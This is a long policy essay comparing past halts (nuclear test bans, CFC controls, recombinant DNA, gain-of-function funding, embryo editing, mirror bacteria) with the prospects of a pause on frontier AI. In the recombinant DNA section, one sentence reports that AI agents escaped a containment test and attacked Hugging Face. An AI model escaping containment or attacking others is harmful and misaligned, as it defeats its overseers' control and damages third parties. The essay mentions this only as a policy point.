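The organisation that prepares for the CTBT already runs most of the treaty's monitoring network. Its head, Robert Floyd, told Chernenko in *«Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям»* that more than 90% of the planned 337 facilities are ready. They detect vibrations in the ground and oceans and very low sounds in the air, and they collect radioactive particles and gases. Russia hosts 32 of them and still sends in its data, although it has withdrawn its ratification.

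Seismometers can usually distinguish a large explosion from an earthquake. An explosion pushes outwards in every direction at once, while an earthquake happens when two blocks of rock slide past each other, and the two leave different patterns of waves. The difference is harder to see in a weak signal. A common formula for explosions in hard rock is:

*magnitude ≈ 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)*

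A one-kiloton explosion, equal to 1,000 tons of TNT, has a magnitude of about 4.5, and a ten-ton explosion has a magnitude of about 3. Earthquakes become roughly ten times as common with each one-point drop in magnitude, so monitors looking for the ten-ton explosion would have about 30 times as many natural tremors to rule out. A country could also muffle an explosion by setting it off in a large cavity.

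Inspectors on the ground could settle many doubtful cases, but they can't demand access until the treaty comes into force. Until then they can only rehearse inspections, as about 250 experts from more than 60 countries did in Namibia in late 2026.

This gap matters because the United States now accuses China and Russia of secret tests, including one in June 2020 at Lop Nur, China's old test site. In March 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told senators that China's underground tests would be "in the hundreds of tons". By the formula above, a 300-ton explosion would have a magnitude of about 4 unless China had muffled it.

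Russia and China deny the charges, and the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026) describes the available seismic data on the 2020 event as inconclusive. The association supports the treaty but accepts that very small explosions could go undetected by the present network. It wants the nuclear powers to agree on voluntary checks at their old test sites before the treaty comes into force.

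### The threat to resume testing

In October 2025 Trump ordered American nuclear weapons tests "on an equal basis" with other countries. Some people expected nuclear explosions, while others thought he meant missile test flights. Lewis and Stein (2025), in *A Return to Nuclear Testing*, an episode of their arms control podcast, point out that he gave the order to the Department of War, which doesn't test nuclear weapons.

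Five months later DiNanno said that the government hadn't decided what a testing programme would look like, but he didn't rule out underground explosions. He argued that secret tests by China and Russia put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage". On 30 September 2026 the NNSA, the agency responsible for American warheads, set off chemical explosives beneath its Nevada site to get better at detecting small nuclear tests elsewhere (NNSA, 2026).

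By late 2026 none of the major powers had openly resumed nuclear explosions. Russia says it would take "appropriate and proportionate countermeasures" if another country resumed them, according to Digi24's *Avertismentul Moscovei privind testele nucleare*. Floyd has warned of a "domino effect" that could get out of control, according to Kommersant's *Глава ПК ОДВЗЯИ предупредил об «эффекте домино» в случае новых ядерных испытаний*.

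An American nuclear test might help America's rivals more than America. The experts quoted in *Experts* (Losey, 2025) agreed that other countries would follow and get a chance to catch up. The United States has carried out more than 1,000 tests and China only 45, so each new one would probably teach Chinese designers more. The country that is ahead therefore has a selfish reason to keep this kind of halt going. That reason disappears if it believes its rivals are cheating, and without inspections it is hard to prove they aren't.

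### New nuclear states and new nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, let the five countries that had tested nuclear weapons before 1967 keep them, while all other members promised not to acquire any. In return, the five promised to work towards disarmament and to share peaceful nuclear technology. International inspectors check civilian nuclear sites, because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined and built weapons, and North Korea joined and then left. That makes nine nuclear-armed countries, far fewer than many people expected in the 1960s. They had 12,241 warheads in January 2025, according to Geo News' *UN nuclear nonproliferation talks fail after four weeks of negotiations* (2026). The treaty's review conference failed in May 2026 for the third time in a row. Goodman (2026),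 in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, blames a deadlock over Iran, and Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, finds members still divided over disarmament, the spread of weapons and peaceful uses.

A fissile material cut-off would be closer to an AI pause, but no such treaty exists. It would ban new production of highly enriched uranium and plutonium for weapons and, in most versions, leave existing stocks alone. The United Nations endorsed the idea in 1993. Negotiations have never properly started, because the conference responsible for them needs every member's consent and Pakistan objects that a cut-off would lock in India's larger stock. The United States, Russia, Britain and France say they have stopped producing the material for weapons anyway. Stopping constrains them little because they already have more than they need, and existing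 stocks would be enough for tens of thousands of bombs.

### Old refrigerators and new CFCs

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are gases that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, air conditioners, spray cans and insulating foam. They are harmless to breathe in small amounts, but they are so stable that they can drift into the upper atmosphere. Sunlight there breaks them apart and releases chlorine, which destroys the ozone that protects living things from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that much of the ozone over Antarctica was disappearing every spring.

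Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later. At first, industrial countries agreed only to halve their production of CFCs by the late 1990s. As the science became clearer and substitutes improved, they tightened the schedule and ended almost all production by 1996. Developing countries had until 2010, and richer countries helped pay for the change. Every member of the United Nations has joined.

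The protocol controls how much of each chemical a country makes and how much it consumes:

*consumption = production + imports − exports*

Running a refrigerator doesn't count as consumption under this formula, so families could keep their existing refrigerators until they wore out. Repairers could refill them with recycled gas or from old stocks. This avoided a vast and unpopular scrapping programme, but the gas in old equipment and foam still leaks. Megan Lickley and colleagues estimated in 2020 that these leaks could delay the recovery of the Antarctic ozone layer by about six years.

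Continued use also created a market for smuggled CFCs. In the mid-1990s, millions of American cars still needed CFCs for air conditioning, and factories in developing countries could still legally produce the chemicals. Smugglers brought in thousands of tonnes, often by labelling new gas as recycled. The two are chemically identical, so customs officers couldn't tell them apart by testing.

Each government reports its own figures, and for years those reports were the main check on compliance. By 2010 reported production of CFC-11, a gas used mostly in foam, was close to zero. In 2018 a team led by Stephen Montzka of the US government's atmospheric agency published evidence in *Nature* that somebody was making it again.

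They worked from air samples taken at remote sites around the world. The amount of CFC-11 in the air changes each year by the amount that people release minus the amount that sunlight destroys, so:

*emissions = change in the total + amount destroyed*

To use round figures close to the real ones, suppose the air contains 5 million tonnes of CFC-11 and sunlight destroys 2% of it, or 100,000 tonnes, each year. If the total falls by only 50,000 tonnes in a year, people must have released the other 50,000. If it then starts to fall by only 35,000 tonnes a year, emissions must have risen to 65,000.

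The actual decline had slowed after 2012. Changes in the winds that mix the atmosphere, or the demolition of old buildings full of foam, could have caused some of the slowdown. Montzka and his colleagues considered these explanations and concluded that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, and that new production was the likely cause. Air samples from Hawaii suggested that the increase came from eastern Asia.

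Reporters and the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then investigated. The agency found 18 companies in China that admitted using CFC-11 to make foam, because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. In 2019 Matthew Rigby and colleagues used measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan to trace roughly half of the global increase, about 7,000 tonnes a year, to eastern China, mainly the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. There weren't enough stations elsewhere to locate the rest.

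China's government inspected factories and prosecuted some producers. By 2019 global emissions had fallen back to about their earlier level. The episode is encouraging because outsiders detected the illegal production without the producers' help. But detection took more than five years, and the illegal production was probably much larger than the extra emissions, since most of the gas stays inside the foam for decades.

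Manufacturers turned to legal substitutes, first hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do almost none. But many HFCs warm the climate thousands of times as strongly as the same weight of carbon dioxide, so governments added them to the protocol in 2016 and are now phasing them down.

The protocol was still in force in 2026, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering. In a 2022 assessment, United Nations agencies projected that the layer would return to its 1980 condition over most of the world by about 2040 and over Antarctica by about 2066.

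### What lay outside the rules

These halts were coherent, and some lasted. A country can decide that it has enough battleships or has learned enough from nuclear explosions, and still want to keep the weapons it has. But in each case people put their money and skill into whatever the agreement still allowed, and the effect on the agreement's purpose depended on what they developed.

The 1963 treaty and the Montreal Protocol reduced the harm that had prompted them, because underground tests spread far less fallout and HFCs leave the ozone layer almost untouched. The naval treaty restrained the most expensive part of the race because cruisers were a poor replacement for battleships. Extra warheads, however, were a cheaper substitute for extra missiles, so the 1972 freeze did little to slow the growth of the two arsenals. An AI pause that covered only pretraining would be most like the 1972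 freeze, because further training, better tools and AI-assisted research all lead to the capabilities that the pause's supporters fear.

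## What happened when risky lines of biological research were paused?

The treaties on battleships, missiles and CFCs limited things that people already knew how to make. Biologists have halted research itself several times, which is closer to what an AI pause would do. Each time, they stopped a few kinds of experiment and the rest of the field continued.

| Halt | Who called for it | What it covered | How long it lasted | Known breaches |
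| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Recombinant DNA, 1974 | 11 American scientists | Two types of gene-splicing experiment | Seven months, followed by strict guidelines | None during the pause, at least one under the guidelines |
| Dangerous viruses, 2014 | The US government | Federal funding for work that could make flu, SARS and MERS viruses more dangerous | Three years and two months | None proven, but one long dispute |
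| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Scientists, then some governments | Pregnancies from edited embryos | No end date | Three children born in China |
| Mirror bacteria, 2024 | 38 scientists | Attempts to build bacteria from mirror-image molecules | No end date | None known |

### The letter of July 1974

Scientists make recombinant DNA by joining DNA from different sources. In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student of Paul Berg's at Stanford, told a summer course about a plan to put genes from SV40 into the bacterium *E. coli*. SV40 is a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and *E. coli* lives in the human gut. Her instructor telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed the experiment (Fredrickson 1991, *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*). By 1973 Herbert Boyer and Stanley Cohen had a simple way to splice DNA and copy it in bacteria. Worried colleagues asked the National Academy of Sciences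 to act, and the Academy turned to Berg for help.

In their 1974 letter to *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or the ability to make toxins. The other would join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria or viruses. They asked only that researchers "carefully weigh" a third type, putting ordinary animal DNA into bacteria. They admitted that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". The pause is often remembered as broader. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, for example, describes a moratorium on recombinant DNA research in general.

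In February 1975 about 150 scientists, 60 of them from outside the United States, met at Asilomar in California to decide whether to end the pause. They agreed that most of the work could resume if the precautions matched the estimated risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* sets out four levels of precaution. The lowest required lab coats and banned eating in the laboratory, while the highest required airlocks, showers and filtered or incinerated air. Some experiments still had to wait, including those with toxin genes or genes from highly dangerous microbes.

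The scientists also planned to use bacteria that could barely survive outside a laboratory. Under the 1976 guidelines from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), one class of weakened *E. coli* had to be so feeble that on average only one in 100 million would survive outside. A millilitre of dense culture holds roughly a billion bacteria, so about 10 would survive if it spilled. A 10-litre spill would leave about 100,000. This helps explain why the scientists at Asilomar also put off experiments with more than 10 litres of culture if the bacteria could make something harmful.

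The pause ended because scientists had a plan for containing the risk, not because anyone had shown that the work was safe. AI developers have no proven safeguard comparable to using bacteria that die outside the laboratory. The agents that attacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test that was supposed to contain them.

The NIH began to relax its guidelines in late 1978 as evidence accumulated. *The recombinant DNA controversy* (Berg and Singer, 1995) reports that by 1995 scientists had done millions of experiments without any documented harm to public health, and that most of the work was unregulated. James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA and had signed Berg's letter, came to regret the pause and called it "a silly emotional response", as quoted in the history of science magazine *Distillations*. But nobody could have known the outcome in 1974, and the pause delayed some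 experiments by a few months, followed by several years of extra precautions.

### The race to make insulin

Berg and Singer, who helped to organise the Asilomar meeting, report that every scientist observed the pause. But it lasted only seven months and covered experiments that few laboratories could yet do. Yi (2025) explains in *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* that commercial pressure grew quickly afterwards. Stanford applied for a patent on gene splicing in November 1974, in the middle of the pause, naming Cohen and Boyer, who had both signed Berg's letter, as the inventors. In April 1976 Boyer helped to found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, and several groups were soon competing to make human insulin in bacteria.

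One group broke the NIH rules. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene with a piece of carrier DNA that the NIH had approved but not yet certified for use. He had confused approval with certification. His colleagues discovered the mistake on 4 February but kept working with the forbidden clones for several weeks before destroying them. A researcher who observed Boyer's laboratory around that time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

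Genentech found a legal way round the rules. Cloning the natural human gene required a laboratory with the highest level of containment, because animal DNA might carry hidden viruses. Boyer hired chemists to build an artificial insulin gene instead, which the guidelines didn't restrict, and by September 1978 Genentech's bacteria were making insulin. As with HFCs and the ozone layer, the substitute avoided the danger behind the rules, since an artificial gene can't contain a hidden virus. An AI company that uses better training methods to stay under a computing limit doesn't avoid the danger behind the limit.

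### Did self-regulation keep legislators out?

Some people value Asilomar mainly because it let scientists write their own rules. Berg and Singer list the lack of restrictive national legislation among its benefits. Scientists' caution made officials willing to adopt guidelines, which the NIH could change much faster than Congress could have changed a law. The NIH also paid for most of the research, so it could enforce the guidelines by withholding funding.

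The pause also attracted legislators' attention. Fredrickson, who directed the NIH at the time, describes about five years of hearings, lawsuits and draft laws after Asilomar. Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015) reports that the New York legislature passed a restrictive bill in 1977, which the governor vetoed after biologists lobbied him. Senator Edward Kennedy wanted a national commission like the ones that regulate atomic energy, but his bill died in a House committee, partly because two of the chairmen involved disliked each other.

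Self-regulation, with some luck, kept Congress from regulating recombinant DNA research, but some local governments passed laws. At the Cambridge city council's request, Harvard and MIT halted some of their research while a board of eight citizens studied the risks, according to Time's *DOOMSDAY*. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules slightly stricter than the NIH's. *Asilomar Goes Underground*, a history of biotechnology around Boston, finds that local laws on recombinant DNA multiplied even as fear of it faded. Academic scientists disliked the laws, but companies welcomed them because investors wanted predictable rules.

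Critics think the purpose all along was to protect scientists' freedom. David Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out discussion of weapons and of engineering human beings. Yi adds that the organisers considered inviting Ethan Signer, an MIT biologist who wanted to discuss who should control the technology, but left him out. *Scientific slop*, a paper about AI and genetics, argues that Asilomar "succeeded rhetorically while failing substantively", because competitive pressure led scientists to abandon most of the restrictions within a decade. That judgement is too harsh, because years of experiments without harm, as well as competition, encouraged the NIH to relax its rules.

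### The funding pause of 2014

In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Biologists call such work gain-of-function research because it gives a virus new abilities. Supporters hoped it would show which natural mutations to watch for, while opponents feared that an altered virus might escape and start a pandemic. Flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to pause this work for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year.

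Accidents at American government laboratories in 2014 revived the argument. One exposed dozens of staff to possibly live anthrax, and in another, a laboratory shipped a mild flu virus contaminated with H5N1. On 17 October the White House stopped new federal funding for research that could reasonably be expected to make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or help them spread through the air between mammals. It asked scientists who already had public or private funding for such research to stop voluntarily. Researchers could still study and test natural viruses.

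The pause initially halted 21 projects. The NIH later exempted 10 of them, five on flu and five on MERS, so these restarted before the pause ended. Some of the MERS researchers needed to adapt the virus to mice so they could test treatments.

Scientists disagreed enormously about the risk. In 2014 the epidemiologists Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby estimated that each laboratory working on dangerous, transmissible flu had a 0.01% to 0.1% chance per year of starting a pandemic. At those rates, ten laboratories working for 10 years would have roughly a 1% to 10% chance of starting at least one. Fouchier calculated that, with his laboratory's precautions, his own work would cause a pandemic less than once in billions of years.

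The government ended the pause on 19 December 2017 without settling this dispute. It set up a panel to review each risky project before it received funding, whatever the pathogen. The panel's early approvals included new work by Fouchier and Kawaoka. Reviewing projects individually is similar to Amodei's preference for judging AI models individually, and it has the same weakness, since a panel can't judge a project well when experts disagree so widely about the danger.

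The closest thing to a breach of the pause involved EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that passed NIH money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China for research on bat coronaviruses. In 2016 the NIH asked whether the pause covered this work, then let EcoHealth continue on condition that researchers stop and report if an altered virus grew more than 10 times as well as the original. In 2021 the NIH said EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which an altered virus made mice sicker than the original did. EcoHealth disputed this. The NIH maintained that the research had never fallen under the pause, while some members of Congress and scientists thought it should have.

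In *Self-Regulation of Science* (2016), Baskin, Gatter and colleagues list the funding pause and the 2014 accidents among the apparent signs that scientists can't regulate themselves. But they think the NIH's first guidelines on recombinant DNA show that self-regulation is possible.

On 5 May 2025 Trump ordered another suspension. His definition of "dangerous gain-of-function research" could cover any infectious microbe or toxin, not just three groups of viruses. He also ended federal support for such work in countries including China and Iran. That summer the NIH told dozens of projects to stop, including some on tuberculosis. The suspension was to last until the White House issued a new policy, which Trump wanted within 120 days, but that deadline passed in September 2025 without one.

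### Edited babies

Gene therapy usually makes changes to a patient's cells that the patient's children do not inherit. Editing an embryo can also change the eggs or sperm of the resulting person, and so affect later generations. In their 1995 article, Berg and Singer reported that many scientists thought no one should even consider heritable editing without clear medical value and complete assurance of safety.

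CRISPR, a cheap and fairly precise way to cut DNA, made the question urgent. In March 2015, 18 scientists and legal experts, again including Berg and Baltimore, wrote in *Science* that people should "strongly discourage" attempts to produce edited babies while society discussed the issue. Stanford Law School's *Of Science, CRISPR-Cas9, and Asilomar* (2015) compares their call with the one in 1974. Later that year Congress barred the US Food and Drug Administration from considering applications to start pregnancies with edited embryos.

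In November 2018 He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, announced that he had edited the embryos of twin girls. He had tried to disable CCR5, a gene that helps HIV enter cells, but didn't reproduce the natural mutation that protects some people. A third edited child was born the following year. Chinese guidelines already forbade such pregnancies, and investigators found that He had forged an ethics approval. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans but hadn't made them public. In December 2019 a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison and fined him 3 million yuan, about $430,000. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in 2021.

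He Jiankui's small team broke a norm that almost every other scientist observed. The team needed a fertility clinic and widely available laboratory equipment, so an inspector counting machines would not have noticed the work. Research on better AI training methods can be just as hard to notice, unlike a frontier training run.

The rest of gene therapy kept growing. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* describes how it developed over half a century from an uncertain science into an established field. In 2023 Britain and the United States approved the first CRISPR medicine, a treatment for sickle cell disease that edits a patient's blood-forming cells. Companies that sell such treatments have reason to oppose heritable editing, because another scandal could hurt them too. In May 2025 three organisations representing cell and gene therapy researchers and companies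 called for a 10-year moratorium on heritable editing. Income from existing models could likewise make AI companies more willing to accept a pause.

Heritable human genome editing is still in dispute. South Africa's health research ethics council issued guidelines in 2024 that set out conditions for it, then repealed them after widespread criticism. *Heritable human genome editing and the politics of law* argues that the critics misread both the law and the guidelines' safeguards. In 2025 Preventive, an American start-up, announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

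Others object to letting scientists lead the debate. After He Jiankui's announcement, scientific academies set up an international commission on heritable editing. *Democratic Governance of Human Germline Genome Editing* (Jasanoff, Hurlbut and Saha, 2019) calls the commission premature and argues that the public should help decide which questions matter. Their earlier article in Issues in Science and Technology, *CRISPR Democracy*, argues that Asilomar, as scientists remember it, is a myth and a poor model for these decisions.

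### Mirror life

Many of life's molecules can exist in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA with right-handed sugars. Chemists can already make some molecules in the opposite form, and a mirror bacterium would consist entirely of these mirror-image molecules.

In December 2024 Katarzyna Adamala, a biologist at the University of Minnesota, and 37 colleagues warned in *Science* that nobody should build a mirror bacterium, which would be made from mirror images of the molecules in ordinary bacteria. Immune systems recognise microbes largely by the shape of their molecules, so a mirror bacterium might infect people, animals and plants without triggering much of an immune response. Viruses that kill ordinary bacteria probably couldn't infect it. It couldn't digest many ordinary nutrients, but it might live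 on simple ones, such as glycerol, whose molecules are identical to their mirror images. The group thought making a mirror bacterium would take at least a decade and a lot of money.

Adamala had been working towards a mirror cell and gave it up. She and her colleagues asked researchers not to create mirror bacteria unless strong evidence showed that they would be safe, and asked funders not to pay for attempts. They wanted work on individual mirror molecules to continue, because the body breaks these molecules down slowly, which could make them useful as long-lasting drugs.

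Two months later, scientists and others met at Asilomar for the 50th anniversary of the first meeting. Mirror life was one theme, and they discussed whether to ban the research or look for responsible ways to do it, according to the Los Angeles Review of Books' *If Anything Can Happen, It Certainly Will*. Rice University's *Biotechnology governance entreaties released, echoing legacy of 1975 recombinant DNA guidelines* reports that participants produced 27 statements on the governance of biotechnology. Paris and Manchester hosted further meetings on mirror life in 2025.

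Scientists have found it harder to agree on how early to stop. A mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that assembles proteins, could make mirror proteins for medicine more easily than chemists can, but it would be a large step towards a mirror cell. Stopping before the mirror ribosome would leave a wide safety margin but give up useful research. Stopping later would allow that research but make the last steps easier for someone who ignored the warning. A limit on AI training involves a similar tradeoff.

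### Why it was easier for biologists to stop

Few people could do the work that these halts covered. The 11 signatories of Berg's letter included several leaders of the field, and the organizers of Asilomar brought in much of the rest of the field with 150 invitations. Public money paid for most recombinant DNA research and for the virus projects paused in 2014, so the US government could stop work by refusing to fund it. The government has little of this power over companies that pay for their own AI training, and would need a law or an agreement with them.

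The halts also cost little revenue. Nobody was selling recombinant DNA products in 1974, and there is no market for a pandemic flu virus. Demand for embryo editing is limited because most couples at risk of passing on a serious genetic disease can already have their embryos tested and choose an unaffected one. Commercial pressure appeared once scientists saw that bacteria could make insulin, and one of the breaches followed within a year of the guidelines.

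Mirror life is the easiest case because nobody has to give up a mirror bacterium or a business that depends on one. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas finds that developers have more readily abandoned technologies that took many uncertain steps to build and earned nothing along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can sell each new model while they work on the next.

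## What do these cases show about whether an AI pause is feasible?

One successful halt proves that such a halt is possible, but it is weak evidence about how likely the next one is, because that also depends on how often people tried and failed. Five successes would be encouraging out of 10 attempts but not out of 100, and nobody has a complete list of the attempts.

Many lists of restrained technologies include inventions that few people wanted, which makes restraint look easier than it is. Such lists also understate how often restraint happens, because they miss ideas that people dropped before anyone wrote much about them.

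### How researchers chose their cases

Matthijs Maas looked for examples of restraint, so his essay for Verfassungsblog collects possible successes. Its examples include nuclear-powered aircraft and Edward Teller's idea for a bomb 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. Some have little to do with danger, such as the mechanical sawmills that English investors ignored for centuries because they wrongly believed Parliament had banned them.

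Maas thinks people underestimate how often governments and companies have held back from developing technologies, because they remember the weapons that treaties failed to stop better than the technologies that nobody built. People may also assume in hindsight that an abandoned technology would never have worked. But he finds that governments and companies often stopped because of cost, doubts about the technology or political infighting. They seem to have acted on concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure in only a few cases, which are the ones most similar to an AI pause.

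His figures on nuclear weapons are more useful because they include the failures. Governments started or considered between 31 and 38 weapons programmes. Nine countries have the bomb today, which suggests that governments abandoned roughly three quarters of the programmes.

That is a good record for slowing the spread of a weapon, but an AI pause needs nearly every capable developer to stop at the same time. If each developer independently had a 75% chance of stopping, the chance that all of them would stop would be 56% with two developers and about 6% with 10. Governments sign treaties to make such decisions depend on one another, so the real chances could be much better, but a pause is clearly easier with fewer developers.

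AI Impacts, a research group, has studied "resisted technological temptations", its term for technologies that somebody had a strong incentive to develop but that people left alone or stopped developing. Its examples include deliberate changes to the climate, vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose, and nuclear power in the United States. These cases suggest that ordinary regulation and public opposition can hold back a valuable technology for decades without a world government.

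American nuclear power also went through a halt in new projects while existing reactors stayed in use. In 1973 the government expected reactors to produce more than half of the country's electricity by 2000. But for 35 years after 1978, companies didn't start building any reactor that they later finished. Existing reactors still supply about a fifth of the country's electricity. The halt happened because safety rules raised the cost of building, demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected, and investors lost interest. No treaty or law required it. However, power companies could burn coal and gas instead, and the halt wasn't worldwide because other countries kept building reactors.

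*Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (Scharre and Lamberth, 2022), published by the Center for a New American Security, a research institute in Washington, covers attempts to control weapons, from ancient bans on poison to modern treaties. Scharre and Lamberth deliberately included failures. They count an attempt as a success only if it changed what countries did, whether or not there was a signed agreement.

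Scharre and Lamberth explain why arms control succeeds or fails with two groups of factors. Countries want to control a weapon when its horror outweighs its military value. They are able to control it when the rule is clear, they can obey it and check that others do, and few countries have to agree. Although nuclear weapons are more horrible, countries have found chemical weapons much easier to give up because chemical weapons are less useful. Scharre and Lamberth also find that an agreement's legal status has little effect on whether countries obey it, and that fear of the other side responding in kind matters far more.

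Simple, complete bans have usually lasted better than rules that allow a weapon in some circumstances. Complicated rules have also worked, mainly in peacetime treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union, where only two governments had to agree. An AI pause between the United States and China would have the same advantages, since it would be made in peacetime by only two governments.

Scharre and Lamberth warn against basing rules for a new technology on technical details, because nobody can predict how it will develop. In 1899 governments banned shells that spread poison gas but overlooked canisters, which Germany used in the First World War. A FLOP limit has the same weakness because it also depends on a technical detail. Scharre and Lamberth recommend rules based on what a weapon is for, but such rules would not stop companies from building frontier AI for peaceful purposes.

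In *Governing dual-use technologies*, Wasil, Barnett and colleagues (2024) studied the purpose, powers and management of five security agreements on technologies with both civilian and military uses, and an actual or alleged breach of each. The agreements were the international inspections of nuclear sites, the American–Russian treaties on long-range nuclear weapons, the separate bans on chemical and biological weapons, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates controls on exports of arms and sensitive technology. The researchers conclude that an AI agreement would probably need strong verification and could attract members by sharing the benefits of safe AI.

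The study covers only five agreements, all of which governments reached, so it can't show how often governments fail to agree. For example, it leaves out the proposed ban on producing new material for nuclear weapons, which has been stalled since the 1990s.

Some of the cases also show that verification alone can't keep an agreement in force. Inspectors confirmed that Iran was keeping to its 2015 nuclear deal, but the United States left the deal in 2018 anyway. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the New START nuclear treaty because of Western support for Ukraine. A dispute over Taiwan could end an AI pause even if inspectors had accounted for every chip.

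### Comparing an AI pause with past halts

| Halt | Perceived military value | Capable actors | Could others see cheating? | Private income at stake | Substitutes | Existing stock | Years held |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI pause with continued use | Very high | A few companies, mostly in two countries | Large training runs, partly; research, hardly | Very high | Existing models, for many uses | Kept | Untried, except for company pauses of a few weeks |
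| Biological weapons, 1975 | Low for most countries | Dozens of countries | Hardly | Very low | Nuclear weapons, for a few countries | Destroyed | 51, with serious breaches from the start |
| Battleships, 1922 | High | Five navies | New ships, yes; extra weight, hardly | Moderate | Cruisers and aircraft carriers | Partly kept | Almost 15 |
| Missile launchers, 1972 | Very high | Two countries | Yes | Moderate | More warheads per missile | Kept | 5, then about 9 under informal limits |
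| Nuclear explosions, 1996 | High | Nine countries | Large tests, yes; tiny ones, hardly | Low | Computer models | Kept | About 30 for the major powers, if none has cheated |
| CFCs, 1987 | None | Many chemical companies | Yes, after some years | Moderate | Good | Equipment kept | About 30 in rich countries |
| Gene splicing, 1974 | Low at the time | A few laboratories | Hardly | Very low at first | Other experiments | None | Seven months |
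| Heritable genome editing, 2015 | Very low | Many laboratories and clinics | Hardly | Low | Embryo testing | None | 11, with one known breach |

The entries for military value, visibility, income and substitutes are judgements, and another author might grade some differently. The number of actors is exact for the navies, the missile launchers and the nuclear-armed countries, but approximate elsewhere. The last two columns are mostly factual, though saying that a rule "held" while a large member was breaking it takes some judgement.

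No earlier halt applied to a technology that had both very high military value and very high private income. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missiles, but few private companies depended on selling more silos. Chemical companies gave up CFCs, but they could sell substitutes, and no army needed CFCs.

The United States and the Soviet Union could each check whether the other was keeping to the limit on missile launchers. Most governments gave up biological weapons without inspections, but they had little interest in having them. An AI pause would restrict a technology that governments badly want, and some violations would be hard to detect.

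These comparisons can't give a probability that an AI pause would work. The table lists six characteristics of each case besides the result. Even if each characteristic had only two possible values, there would be 64 combinations, and the seven past cases can cover at most seven of them. Nobody can tell from so few cases which characteristic made the difference.

### Reasons to think rivals could agree

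The Cold War treaties show that governments don't have to like or trust each other to accept limits. The United States and the Soviet Union signed their first agreement on missile launchers when each could destroy the other. Each wanted the other to stop adding launchers and could see whether it had.

AI also has relatively few leading developers. Many companies can copy a method or run a downloaded model, but far fewer can build a model more capable than any that exists. A pause would first need the cooperation of those few companies. Preventing an invention is usually easier than stopping its spread, because people who copy it already know it works and can often start from an existing design.

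Advanced chips are the best physical point of control because few factories make them. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, believes China's own chip industry is probably "many years behind", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. If he is right, the United States and its allies could do a lot to enforce a limit on computing power for some time.

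But the United States uses that power to keep its lead. On 16 November 2026 it tightened its chip restrictions again, including those on data centres abroad where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said Chinese buyers were ordering few of the chips they were still allowed to import, as China tried to build its own supply. The controls give China a strong reason to build that supply, and a later pause would be harder to verify if American officials couldn't count the chips made in China.

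OpenAI and Anthropic have also held back some of their work for weeks at a time without a law requiring it. This shows that a company can stop a training run and keep serving its customers, but not that it would do so for years while its competitors caught up.

### Reasons to doubt it

AI is useful for almost everything, so it is harder to separate what to prohibit from what to allow, and stopping would mean giving up more benefits. Scharre and Lamberth compare a military ban on all AI to a 19th-century promise to fight without any product of the industrial revolution. They expect governments to have more success with limits on particular military uses. A halt on frontier training is much narrower than a ban on all AI, but it would still delay new medicines and software as well as new weapons.

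Copying also weakens a pause, because a country that falls behind can learn from the leader's models. In September 2026 three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract abilities from Claude and GPT by distillation, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China’s AI development* (2026). China's commerce ministry called the claim groundless and said that many AI companies use distillation. Whether or not the accusation is true, it gives American officials another reason to doubt that China would stop at the same point as the United States.

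Diplomacy may also be too slow. In a June report, Anthropic called for a way for leading labs in several countries to slow down or pause together. It cited the treaty that removed medium-range missiles from the American and Soviet arsenals. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) replies that missiles changed slowly, while several generations of AI models could appear before governments finished negotiating. The paper is an academic analysis, not an official Chinese position.

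The talks on missile launchers took two and a half years. If a new generation of AI models appears every six months, five would appear in that time. But the naval powers reached agreement in Washington in only 12 weeks, because their leaders already wanted to save money. Governments that wanted an AI pause could agree on a simple freeze first and work out the details later.

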